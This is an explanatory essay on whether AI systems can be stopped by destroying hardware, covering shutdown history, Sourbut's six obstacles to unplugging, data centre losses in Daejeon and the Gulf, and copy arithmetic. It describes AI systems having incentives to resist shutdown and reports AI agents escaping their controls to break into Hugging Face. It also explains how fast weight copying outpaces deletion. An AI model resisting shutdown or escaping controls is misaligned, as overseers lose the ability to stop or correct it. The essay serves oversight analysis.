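# Can an AI system be stopped by destroying its hardware? The "throw it out a window" maxim and its limits

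## The saying and what it claims

"Never trust a computer you can't throw out a window" is a saying that quotation collections credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The joke reflects a belief many people hold about artificial intelligence (AI), that a dangerous system would still be a physical machine, so somebody could always stop it by removing, smashing or unplugging it. This is true of a program that exists only on one laptop, but a commercial AI model is harder to stop because it may run in several buildings in several countries. A company, regulator or court that wanted to stop such a model by destroying its hardware would have to know which machines to destroy, find them, have the right to touch them, accept the loss of whatever else ran on them, and make sure nobody had kept a copy of the model.

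### Where the saying comes from

The attribution to Wozniak is plausible but unproven, and it has no known date or occasion. Linux Today's *Wise and True Sayings About Computers*, an undated list, includes the line under Wozniak's name, but its compiler warns that some of the attributions may be wrong. The earliest dated appearance found so far is a blog post by ritalovestowrite (2013), *Steve Wozniak 8.11.13 Thought of the Day*, which quoted the line on Wozniak's 63rd birthday without giving a source. The saying is probably older, and newspaper or Usenet archives may contain an earlier printing or point to a different author.

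A similar saying has a much better documented origin. When Steve Jobs introduced the Macintosh on stage on January 24, 1984, its speech synthesizer read out a short speech that included the maxim "Never trust a computer you can't lift." The speech presented this as something the Macintosh had thought of when it first met an IBM mainframe. *The first Mac's speechwriter, unmasked!*, by the advertising writer Ken Segall, identifies the speechwriter as Steve Hayden, who had also written Apple's "1984" commercial and who confirmed his authorship to Segall many years later. Susan Kare of Apple had telephoned Hayden in a panic, wanting something to prove that the computer could talk, and had given him "half an hour or so" to write it. Hayden faxed the text from Los Angeles, and Apple accepted it without revisions.

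A mainframe filled a room, belonged to an institution, and had specialists who ran it for everyone else, so the joke about lifting a computer was also about who controlled it. The window version keeps that point and adds the idea of destroying the machine. One line may have come from the other, given Wozniak's place in Apple's history, but no document shows it.

In the same year, Sun Microsystems, which made powerful desktop computers for engineers, adopted the slogan "The Network is the Computer." Sun designed its machines to work together, so that a person at one desk could use files and programs on another machine. Throwing the box on the desk out of a window would have removed only one part of the computer, in Sun's sense of the word, and perhaps not an important part. Most computing has since come to depend on networked machines, and large AI systems depend on them more than most.

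Wozniak signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 he also signed the institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

### The saying as an argument

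Put as an argument, the saying has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every program needs hardware to run on.
2. People can reach that hardware and destroy it.
3. So people can stop any program.

The first premise is sound. An AI model runs as arithmetic on chips that draw electricity. At any given moment it is on particular machines at a particular address, though phrases such as "in the cloud" can suggest otherwise. The second premise is true of any one machine, given time and access. Data centers are solid buildings, but fires have gutted them and military strikes have hit them in the Gulf.

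The weak point is the step from the premises to the conclusion. A program always runs on some machine, but it does not follow that it always runs on the same machine. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift, and the textbook example is the inference from "everyone has a mother" to "someone is everyone's mother". Suppose a shop keeps its stock list in a program on a single computer, with a backup on a memory stick in a drawer. If the owner throws the computer out of the window, the program stops, but the owner can run it again from the backup on another computer.

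The conclusion therefore holds only if "the hardware" means every machine that runs the program and every machine that could run it. Another option is to destroy every stored file from which someone could restart the program, but those files sit on disks and memory sticks, so "the hardware" would have to include all of these. Either way, someone would have to destroy a collection of objects rather than one computer, and there may be many of them and no certain way to identify them all.

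Long before there were computer networks, the British mathematician Alan Turing explained in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) why one computer can stand in for another. He called digital computers universal because, with the right program, one can replace any rival design of calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. It does this by calculating what the other machine would do and printing the same answers. What a computer does therefore depends on its program, which is not tied to particular hardware.

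Turing said that one universal machine can substitute for another only if it has enough storage and speed. This condition restores some of the saying's force, because it limits how many machines can run a given program. Turing guessed that imitating a human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the few computers then in existence. For a very demanding program, the number of suitable machines may be small, and how far the saying applies to a given AI system depends largely on that number.

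### What an AI system consists of

A program is a set of instructions in a file, and it does nothing until a computer loads the instructions into memory and carries them out. Engineers call a running program a process, and one file can give rise to thousands of processes on thousands of machines. Cutting the power to a machine ends its processes immediately but leaves the file on its disk unchanged.

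An AI model such as those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A comparatively small, ordinary program reads the weights and does the arithmetic. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A "copy" can mean either a stored file of the weights or a running instance of the system, and a power cut stops running instances but leaves stored files intact.

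Companies produce the weights by training. They start with numbers that are close to random and adjust them repeatedly, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs are good. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. Running the finished model to answer requests is called serving, and serving one copy takes far less hardware than training. Making another copy requires only copying the weights, not repeating the training. Destroying the site where a company trained a model may therefore delay the next model by months or years, but it does not affect the finished one if the weights are also stored elsewhere.

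A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. To make it an agent that can carry a task through many steps, engineers surround it with a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model memory, tools and tasks. The harness may run on one company's machines and the model on another's. Destroying the harness stops the agent but leaves the model available to any other harness.

Most of this hardware is in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of computers and their power supplies, cooling and network connections. A cloud company owns or leases many such buildings and rents out computing by the hour or the second. Its software places each customer's program on whatever machines have room. The customer can usually choose the region but seldom knows which building or shelf holds the machine running the program.

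Three parties share control of such a system, and they are often different companies. The developer trained the model, the deployer puts it to use, and the host owns the building or the machines. If an airline answers its passengers with a chatbot, the airline is the deployer, the developer may be a firm in California, and the host may be a cloud company with a building in Ireland. A passenger who throws a phone out of a window ends one conversation. The airline can withdraw its chatbot but has no access to the machines that run it. The host can cut the power, though it may not know which of its machines are running the chatbot. The developer can probably refuse all further requests with a command, which would be enough as long as nobody else has the weights. But anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has no list of the people who have them.

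### Seventy-five years of pulling the plug

The idea of stopping a thinking machine by cutting its power is about as old as serious discussion of thinking machines. Turing raised it in the talk in which he explained universality. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast the talk on May 15, 1951, according to the archive record of his typescript. Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He added that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

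Turing's sentence about turning off the power begins with "Even if we could". He granted the possibility to make a point about human pride, not to propose an off switch, and he did not examine whether turning off the power would work. In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he expected that machines would at some stage take control, and remarked that there would be no question of their dying.

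Barack Obama made the best-known modern version of the remark while he was president, in a conversation that *Wired* magazine arranged with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. MIT News reported that the conversation appeared online on October 12, 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, published the relevant extract. "You just have to have somebody close to the power cord," Obama said, and the transcript marks a laugh. That person would yank out the electricity "right when you see it about to happen".

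Obama was joking. In the serious part of his answer, he said he had told his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over than about hostile people breaking into computer systems. Still, the belief behind the joke requires a single cord, someone nearby who is willing and allowed to pull it, and a warning to that person. Ito had just given a reason to expect a warning when he argued that general AI would need a dozen or two separate breakthroughs, which people could watch for as they came.

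Donald Trump offered a different picture in September 2026, in a week when several researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that rogue AI, which acts outside human control in ways its makers did not intend, could destroy humanity. "We'll have a little gear," Trump said, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. "Boom." He had made the remark by September 9, when Senator Bernie Sanders replied that there would be no "little gear" and called for an immediate pause in development, in a post reproduced in The Poke's *Donald Trump was asked how he'd stop AI destroying humanity* (2026). CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that Trump used the phrase in its title about an AI takeover in a telephone call to a technology conference, while members of both parties were supporting a bill named the AI Kill Switch Act.

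Every computer has a power supply, but someone has to design and install the kind of gear Trump described before an emergency. Such a device is usually called a kill switch, a term that covers any physical, electronic or software mechanism that people prepare in advance to stop a system quickly. However, Trump's example was a robot, which suits the saying best because it looks like a single object, even when the model that controls it runs elsewhere.

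Axios objected that no such button exists, because a company can turn off individual servers but a powerful AI system runs across many of them and has no single plug. This is physically accurate, but the company that operates the servers can still send one command to all of them. The lack of a single plug is a much greater obstacle for outsiders, whether they have a court order or intend to smash the hardware, than for the people who already control the servers.

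### Six things that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. He wrote up his answer in *Can't we just unplug it?* for others who face the same question. AI researchers usually answer it by discussing motives. A system pursuing almost any task will often do better at it if nobody switches the system off, which gives it an incentive to prevent that. Sourbut mostly set motives aside and listed six properties that make things hard to shut down, whether or not they have minds. Most of his examples come from outside computing.

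Two of them cause people to act too late. *Rapidity* means that the damage happens before anyone can respond, as in a flash flood that is too fast even for someone with access to the right floodgate. The AI version that researchers discuss most is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, each round faster than the last. *Imperceptibility* means that people don't notice the danger in time, as in a coup whose plotters look loyal until the day they act. People can fail to notice that a system is gaining power, or they can see that it has power but not that its use will be harmful. Sourbut added that researchers could not yet read a model's aims from its weights, and that watching its behavior can never give a general guarantee about what it will do next.

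In one real case that was detected late, AI agents escaped their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios. With a day's notice, the responders would have had plenty of time to cut the power.

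*Robustness*, in Sourbut's list, means that a system survives the loss of some of its parts, as an ant colony survives the loss of many ants. Software engineers aim for this. They regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw and plan explicitly for someone pulling the power supply out of some of the machines. Stopping such a system by force therefore involves two tasks, where the saying allows for one: finding every part that could keep it going and dealing with each of them. Sourbut judged that the AI systems of the time could not yet build such redundancy for themselves. That judgment predates the agents that got into Hugging Face, but whether AI systems can do this makes little difference in most cases, since human engineers supply the redundancy anyway.

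*Expansionism* covers replication, spread and growth, and the clearest example is a computer virus. Each new copy is one more thing to remove, and as long as every copy can make further copies, growth is exponential, so it seems negligible at first and then becomes very fast. Software is easy to copy, and Sourbut pointed out that people may do the copying well before any AI system attempts it. People usually stop such a process by removing the resources it depends on. For software, those are computers with spare capacity and weak security, and the world has a great many of them.

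The remaining two properties concern the people around the machine more than the machine. *Dependence* makes a large bank "too big to fail". Governments keep it open because closing it would do so much damage elsewhere, and everyone who would suffer has a reason to resist the closure. *Defence* means that the system, or someone acting for it, can hit back or threaten to. An army is the obvious example, but Sourbut's list also includes large companies. The means of defence include publicity and legal protection as well as weapons and hacking, so a well-funded owner with good lawyers may be enough to give a system this property.

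The list gives questions to ask about a system but no way to measure the answers. The categories overlap, as Sourbut acknowledged. A system that replicates also becomes more robust, and slow, unnoticed growth can have the same effect as fast, visible growth. All six are matters of degree, and enough of any one can defeat an attempt to unplug the system. A laptop with a single program and no backup has practically none of them, which is why the saying works for laptops. The airline's chatbot is robust from launch because the cloud company sells robustness as a feature, and the airline becomes somewhat dependent on the chatbot as soon as it lets its telephone staff go.

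That fits the order in which Sourbut expected the obstacles to arise. Developers who compete for customers have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, quick to improve and hard to do without, so ordinary business leads to robustness, rapidity and dependence. Imperceptibility, defence and expansionism are more useful to a system than to its makers, and Sourbut thought that, barring mistakes or malice, they would mostly come later, with AI that understands its own situation. The first serious resistance to unplugging would come from dependence, perhaps as much from users who had grown fond of an AI companion as from businesses that needed the service. Sourbut also asked who the "we" deciding to pull the power cord would be, which Obama's remark about the cord does not address, and left the question largely open.

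## What has to be destroyed for a program to be gone

A court that orders a company to stop a program may have any of three results in mind: the running process ends, the stored file is lost so that nobody can restart the program from it, or the service stays down for the people who rely on it. Throwing a laptop with no backup out of a high window may achieve all three, but in a data center one can happen without another. A power cut ends a process without erasing the file, a fire can destroy a file while the service continues from another building, and a service can stay down for weeks although every file it needs is safe.

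### Processes, files and services

A process exists in a computer's working memory. The usual kind, dynamic random-access memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charges leak, so the chip has to read and rewrite them many times a second. Without power it can't, and the contents are lost, usually within seconds. Accelerators hold a model's weights in the same kind of memory while they work, so switching off an accelerator erases its copy of the weights as completely as crushing it would.

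A drive keeps its data when the power is off. A hard disk stores bits by magnetizing tiny areas of its surface in one direction or the other, and a solid-state drive stores them by trapping electrons behind an insulating layer. Engineers call drives non-volatile and working memory volatile. When the power returns, a server reads its programs from a drive and starts them again, often without anyone's help.

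When a machine loses power, a running process loses some of its work, such as a chatbot's half-written answer. An agent may lose less, because its harness commonly saves its notes and progress to a database so that it can resume after a crash. The database is on drives, often in another machine.

Users of a service send requests to an address, where software passes each request to whichever process is free. If one process ends, the others take over its requests. If every process is lost, the operator needs several things to restore the service: the file of model weights, suitable machines, network connections, the databases and other services the program relies on, and staff who know how it all fits together. The service stays down if any of these is missing. Given time and money, the operator can buy new machines and connections and hire new staff. The weights of a large model are much harder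 to replace, because without a copy the developer would have to repeat the training. They are also the easiest part to copy in advance.

### Erasing a file from a drive

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The data stays on the drive until something else overwrites it, and recovery software can often find it. Organizations that need more certainty use what is called media sanitization. The main American guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), describes this as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The definition is relative because an intelligence service may be able to recover data that a curious buyer of used drives could not.

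The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) distinguished three methods by how much effort to recover the data each can defeat and by what is left of the drive. NIST released the final version, SP 800-88 Revision 2, on September 26, 2025. It is the current edition and replaced one from 2014.

| Method | What the person does | Who can no longer recover the data | The drive afterwards |
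|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location that a user can address, or resets the device to its factory state | Someone using the drive's ordinary connection | Usable |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own erase commands, erases the encryption key, or applies a strong enough magnetic field to an older magnetic disk | Someone with a state-of-the-art laboratory | Possibly reusable |
| Destroy | Disintegrates, burns, melts, pulverizes or shreds the drive | Someone with a state-of-the-art laboratory | Unusable for storage |

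A fall from a window would probably not meet the standard for "destroy". Chandramouli and Hibbard warned that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a drive may damage only part of it, and that a laboratory may be able to read the rest. They advised against relying even on shredding and pulverizing for anything but the least sensitive data, because of how densely drives now store data. Overwriting can leave old data in places that the user has no way to address. A drive may have 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but offer its user only 900, keeping the rest as spare capacity.

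This guidance is meant to protect secrets, which requires more thorough destruction than stopping a program does. A spy who recovers a thousandth of a drive may find a valuable memo, but a model can't run on that fraction of its weights. Damage that fails NIST's test may therefore still ruin a weights file. But if a fall crushes the case and leaves the storage chips intact, a data recovery firm may get back the entire file.

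Cryptographic erasure makes the data on an encrypted drive unreadable by erasing the key, while the encrypted data stays in place. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, this typically takes a fraction of a second, and it may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage, since the customer has no access to the physical drives. It works only if the drive was already encrypting when the data arrived and the owner erases every copy of the key, including any in backups or held by third parties. Any unencrypted copy of the data made earlier remains readable.

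All three methods assume that the organization already knows where its information is, as Chandramouli and Hibbard stated openly. Their guidance did not cover how to find that information, and they expected an organization that failed to find it to lose control of some of its drives. The guidance tells an official how to deal with a drive already in hand, but a program is gone only when the official has dealt with every drive that holds it.

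### The Daejeon fire

A fire in South Korea produced all three results in one building on the evening that NIST's final text came out. Workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which runs much of the government's computing. According to The Korea Times (2025), sparks from a battery started the fire, which burned 384 batteries. Firefighters contained it after 10 hours and put it out after nearly 22. About 100 people got out safely, and one worker had minor burns.

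The fire destroyed 96 systems, meaning whole applications, such as the national portal for complaints, rather than single machines. Staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. On October 9, officials corrected the number of affected systems from 647 to 709, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

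The 551 systems that the fire had not touched lost only their running processes. Staff began restarting them within days, starting with those that mattered most to public safety, property and the economy, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). By the morning of October 2, only 110 of 647 systems were running again. Even if all 110 were undamaged ones, some 440 undamaged systems were still down after nearly a week. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* described crews taking equipment apart, removing dust and testing it before they could use it again. Intact files can evidently stay out of service for a long time if the equipment around them is damaged or dirty.

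TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 systems that burned had backups. A backup is a stored copy of the data, and it is of no immediate use without machines to run on. The government mostly lacked standby servers, a second set of machines that can take over at once. Only 28 of the 647 systems had them, and none of the 96 did, according to figures from the office of National Assembly member Yoon Kunyoung in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). About 19 others continuously copied their data to storage at a second site, which preserves the data, but restoring service this way takes longer than with standby servers.

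Even systems reported to have a backup may not have been fully recovered. Only 352 of the 647 systems had a backup at a remote site, so some of the 95 may have had theirs in the building that burned. The agency said it copied over 60 percent of the data in its main systems online every day and offline at the end of each month. The fire was on September 26, so a system whose only surviving copy was the offline one from the end of August would have lost nearly four weeks of records.

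The remaining system, the G-Drive, had no backup. It was online storage where officials kept their working documents, up to 30 gigabytes each. An interior ministry official explained that it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage", unlike the other systems, and said it was completely lost. The ministry put the loss at about 858 terabytes and actual users at 125,000, though Yoon's office gave a figure of about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most, because its staff had reportedly kept all their work on the G-Drive and none on their own computers.

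Even this loss was partial, because officials submit documents for approval through a separate system called Onnara, which keeps its own copies. The interior ministry believed that all final government reports had survived there. The fire destroyed drafts, notes and working files, except, presumably, those that somebody had also emailed or printed. At the end of October Lee Jaeyong, the agency's director, spoke of "no significant data loss", but he can only have meant the other systems.

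The recovery took much longer than the government had hoped. Three days after the fire, it expected rebuilding the 96 destroyed systems at a cloud center in Daegu to take at least two weeks, according to MLex, and up to a month, according to Lee (2025) in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. By October 9, staff had restored 27 percent of the corrected total of 709 systems. By October 31, they had restored 631, including all 40 in the most important category, Asia Business Daily reported. On November 14, they finished the 696 systems that were to stay in Daejeon, leaving 13 to complete in Daegu, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. On December 30, 95 days after the fire, the ministry announced that all 709 were working, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire'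 Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

The 709 systems presumably include the G-Drive, as one of the 96 that burned. If so, it came back into service without its old files, unlike the 551 systems that staff had switched off.

Ninety-five days is a long interruption, and it might be enough for someone who wanted to stop an AI system. But the delay came largely from the lack of standby servers. A commercial AI service that runs in several cities could lose one building and continue from the others, perhaps more slowly, without having to be restored.

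### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Cloud companies sell this kind of protection. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides the world into regions, such as the United Arab Emirates or Bahrain, and each region into availability zones. Each zone is a group of one or more data centers, separated from the region's other zones so that a fire or power failure in one should leave the rest running. The UAE region has three zones. A customer can run a program in two or three zones at once, and some AWS services automatically spread their data over several.

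This arrangement came under attack in March 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. AWS (2026) recorded the consequences in its public status log. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects," as the company first called them, struck a data center in the UAE zone mec1-az2 and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the site, including the generators.

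The design worked for most of a day. AWS directed traffic away from the damaged zone, and customers who ran their programs in several zones were unaffected. S3, its file storage service, is built to withstand the total loss of one zone and kept operating normally. About seventeen hours after the first strike, a second zone, mec1-az3, lost power, and S3 began to fail often when customers tried to store or retrieve files. Programs already running in the third zone mostly kept going, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region.

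On March 2, a drone strike near a data center in Bahrain damaged one zone. AWS shifted traffic to the region's other zones and soon began urging customers to copy their data out of the region. A second zone failed in April, and the entire region became unavailable. By April 30, AWS was telling customers that it would need several months to restore normal operations in either country.

On September 15, AWS announced what it could not restore.

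| Zone | Damage | State on September 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, mec1-az2 | Drone strike and fire, March 1 | AWS could not restore data held only there |
| UAE, mec1-az3 | Drone strike, March 2 | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, mec1-az1 | Disruption through its links to the other two | Recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, mes1-az2 | Drone strike nearby, March 2 | AWS could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region |
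| Bahrain, a second zone | Disruption in April | AWS could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region |

AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". A customer there could have followed the usual advice to keep copies in separate zones and still lost everything. The company had assessed all the affected equipment and "exhausted every option". Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* treated this as permanent loss, and for the customers it is. AWS said more cautiously that it was "unable to restore access", which does not establish that the media met NIST's standard for destruction, under which even a laboratory cannot read them.

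Most customers lost little because they had already moved their systems elsewhere. AWS had advised them from the start to restore from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. They could do this only if they had kept remote backups, which are the customer's responsibility, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* pointed out. Users could find a move almost unnoticeable. Oh Dear, a company that checks whether websites are working, moved its Bahrain checks to Bangalore and told customers in *Retiring our Bahrain uptime checker location* that nothing would change for most of them.

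AWS listed Amazon Bedrock, through which companies use AI models from Anthropic, Meta and other developers, among its disrupted services in the UAE. The strikes are a real case of an AI service losing its hardware to military attack. Customers lost a nearby place to run the models, but the models themselves were never in danger, because Amazon also had them on machines on other continents and their developers had their own copies.

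The destruction in Daejeon and the Gulf permanently removed only what existed nowhere else, which was the G-Drive and the data that some customers had kept only in Bahrain. Everything else came back or moved, sometimes after months. The amount of force made little difference. A battery accident erased 858 terabytes, while programs from buildings hit by drones were running in Europe a few days later. An official considering whether destroying a site would end an AI system should therefore ask what copies exist outside it before asking how to destroy what is inside.

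Such attacks can also lead owners to plan data centers that are harder to destroy. The UAE is revising its plans for a large AI data center project and is considering spreading out the facilities, putting some underground and making them blast-resistant, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Using more sites would also provide more places to keep copies of a program.

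### The arithmetic of many copies

Suppose a regulator knows of *k* copies of a file and sends people to destroy each one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* copies are destroyed is *p*ᵏ. A *p* of 0.95 would be a good rate for work across many sites and several countries, but at that rate the probability of destroying every copy is about 60% for 10 copies and 0.6% for 100.

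| Number of copies | Probability that all are gone | Probability that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

With 14 or more copies, it is more likely than not that at least one survives. One surviving copy is enough to restart the program, so an effort that destroys 19 of 20 copies, the average result, would fail even though it might look like a success. To be 95 percent sure of removing all 20, the regulator would need each attempt to succeed with a probability of about 0.997, or roughly one failure in 390 attempts.

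These figures assume that the regulator knows about every copy. If there is also an unlisted copy, the probability of destroying it is practically zero, and so is the probability of destroying every copy, however thorough the work on the other 20.

The calculation also assumes that zones fail independently, as do engineers who spread data across several zones. Bahrain shows how that assumption can be wrong. If two zones each have a one in 1,000 chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But a war that reaches one zone is likely to reach its neighbor. If losing the first zone raises the chance of losing the second to one in two, the chance of losing both is one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

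Links of this kind help someone trying to remove every copy. Suppose that in half of all cases a single cause eliminates every copy together, and that in the other half each copy is eliminated independently with probability 0.90. Each copy still has a 0.95 probability of being eliminated, as before, but the probability that all 20 are eliminated is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90²⁰, or about 0.56 instead of 0.36. With only three copies, the link hardly matters, and the probability stays at about 0.86. No link can raise the probability above 0.95, the figure for a single copy. In the extreme case, where the copies are either all eliminated or all survive, there is a 5 percent chance that they all survive.

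Cryptographic erasure deliberately links copies so that they can be destroyed together. If a developer encrypts all its stored copies under one key, erasing the key and switching off the machines that hold the weights in working memory makes every copy unusable, wherever it is. The regulator then has to account for copies of the key instead of copies of a large file, which is easier only if the developer has guarded the key carefully and nobody has kept the weights unencrypted. Distance weakens the link between copies, because an attack in one region may not reach another. The customers who left Bahrain for Europe or Asia put their copies in places like Frankfurt or Bangalore, which a drone campaign in the Gulf does not reach.

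Copying is also quick, so *k* may not stay constant. A one-terabyte weights file, which could hold 500 billion weights at two bytes each, contains 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second moves the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Real transfers take somewhat longer, because the network adds some data of its own and the drives at each end have to keep up. Over a one-gigabit connection, such as an office might have, the same file takes about two and a quarter hours. A 140-gigabyte file would cross the faster link in less than two minutes.

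At that speed, copying the G-Drive's 858 terabytes out of the building would have taken nearly eight days. A large weights file is less than a five-hundredth of that size, and its owner has more reason to keep a spare. In the seventeen hours between the loss of the first and second zones in the UAE, a one-terabyte file could have been sent abroad more than 70 times in a row, if the link still worked. Customers in Bahrain had about a month or more. A regulator who erased copies one site at a time would therefore have to prevent new copying first, or the number of copies could grow during the erasing.

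## Finding the machines that can run the system

An official who wants to destroy every copy of an AI system needs a complete list of the machines that run it. How long that list could be depends on how many machines have enough storage and speed to run the system. Published figures show how many chips and servers a current AI model needs.

### Training sites and serving sites

The accelerators that train a large model work on a single calculation for weeks or months and must constantly exchange results, so the developer puts them on one campus, or on a few connected by very fast links. Such a campus may use as much electricity as a city, and its substations and cooling plants appear in planning documents and satellite images.

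Serving a model is much easier to split across sites than training one. Each copy of the finished model answers its own requests and doesn't need to communicate with the others, so an operator can run forty copies in Virginia and one in Dublin. Operators spread copies out for reliability and to give users faster answers from a nearby building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting electricity to AI systems, concluded that the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

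### How much hardware one copy needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a good example because its weights are public. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. "Parameters" is another name for the weights. Multiplying their number by the bytes that each one takes up gives the memory the model needs:

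- at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.8 trillion × 2 = 5.6 terabytes
- at 4 bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion × 0.5 = 1.4 terabytes

The 4-bit figure is the relevant one. The model's predecessor, K3, is the same size and was trained to work with 4-bit weights, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The K3 file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That is somewhat larger than the estimate because the 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and some parts of the model use more bits.

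The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each word or piece of a word. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because any parameter may be needed for the next word or piece.

NVIDIA's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory. Dividing the file's 1,561 gigabytes by 288 gives 5.4, so six chips could hold it. An operator also needs memory for the conversations in progress, but these chips usually come eight to a server, so one server is enough. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, describes the fit as tight. Older chips have less memory, so the model needs more of them. The table compares this division with working setups from vLLM, from NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* deployment page and from Spheron (2026), which rents out accelerators.

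| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the file | Chips in a published setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 (vLLM) |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 (vLLM) |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 32 (NVIDIA) |
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 (Spheron) |

These are minimums for a single copy. For efficient service to many users, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators working together. That can still fit in one cabinet, since one of NVIDIA's rack systems holds 72. An official who wants to eliminate the model has to plan around the minimum, because even one slow copy would keep it running.

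According to NVIDIA's user guide, a B300 server is 44 centimeters high, 48 wide and 90 deep, and weighs between 123 and 168 kilograms, so it would be hard to throw out of a window. It draws 14.5 kilowatts, about as much as ten portable heaters. The electricity for a 100-megawatt campus could run almost 7,000 of these servers, but a single one in an office building or a university basement would not stand out on an electricity bill. A user could also rent a server instead of owning one. In November 2026, Spheron offered one for $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day, although a rental does leave a billing record.

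The amount of hardware needed to run a model can also shrink after its release. A group called QuantTrio compressed most of K3's weights to 2.5 bits each. The compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, fits on one server with eight H200 chips, while NVIDIA's setup uses four such servers. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but an official who listed only sites with at least four H200 servers would now miss some that could run the model.

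Developers of closed models seldom publish how large those models are. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* (July 2026) that 2.8 trillion parameters was at the upper end of the possible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus and near the bottom for its larger Mythos. If that is about right, one copy of a leading closed model also needs between one server and a few racks.

### Who could write the list

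Who knows which machines run a model depends on how the developer distributes the weights. This is a separate question from how many machines could run it.

| Arrangement | Who could list the machines | How complete the list would be |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's own site | The developer | Nearly complete for running copies, less so for stored files |
| Closed model in several cloud regions | The developer and the cloud companies together | Nearly complete, but soon out of date |
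| Closed model licensed to run on customers' machines | Each customer; the developer can list only the customers | As good as the customers' records |
| Open-weight model that people have downloaded | Nobody | Large commercial hosts and little else |

A developer already has a list of the copies running at its own site, because its software can't send requests to machines it doesn't know about. Stored files are harder to track, because engineers make backups and researchers save test versions, perhaps without recording each one. If someone has stolen the weights, the developer's records won't include the thief's copy.

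When a closed model runs in the cloud, the developer knows which accounts and regions it uses, and the cloud company can match those to buildings and racks. But the cloud company's software keeps starting, stopping and moving programs, so the two companies would have to freeze those changes or keep updating the list of machines while officials worked through it.

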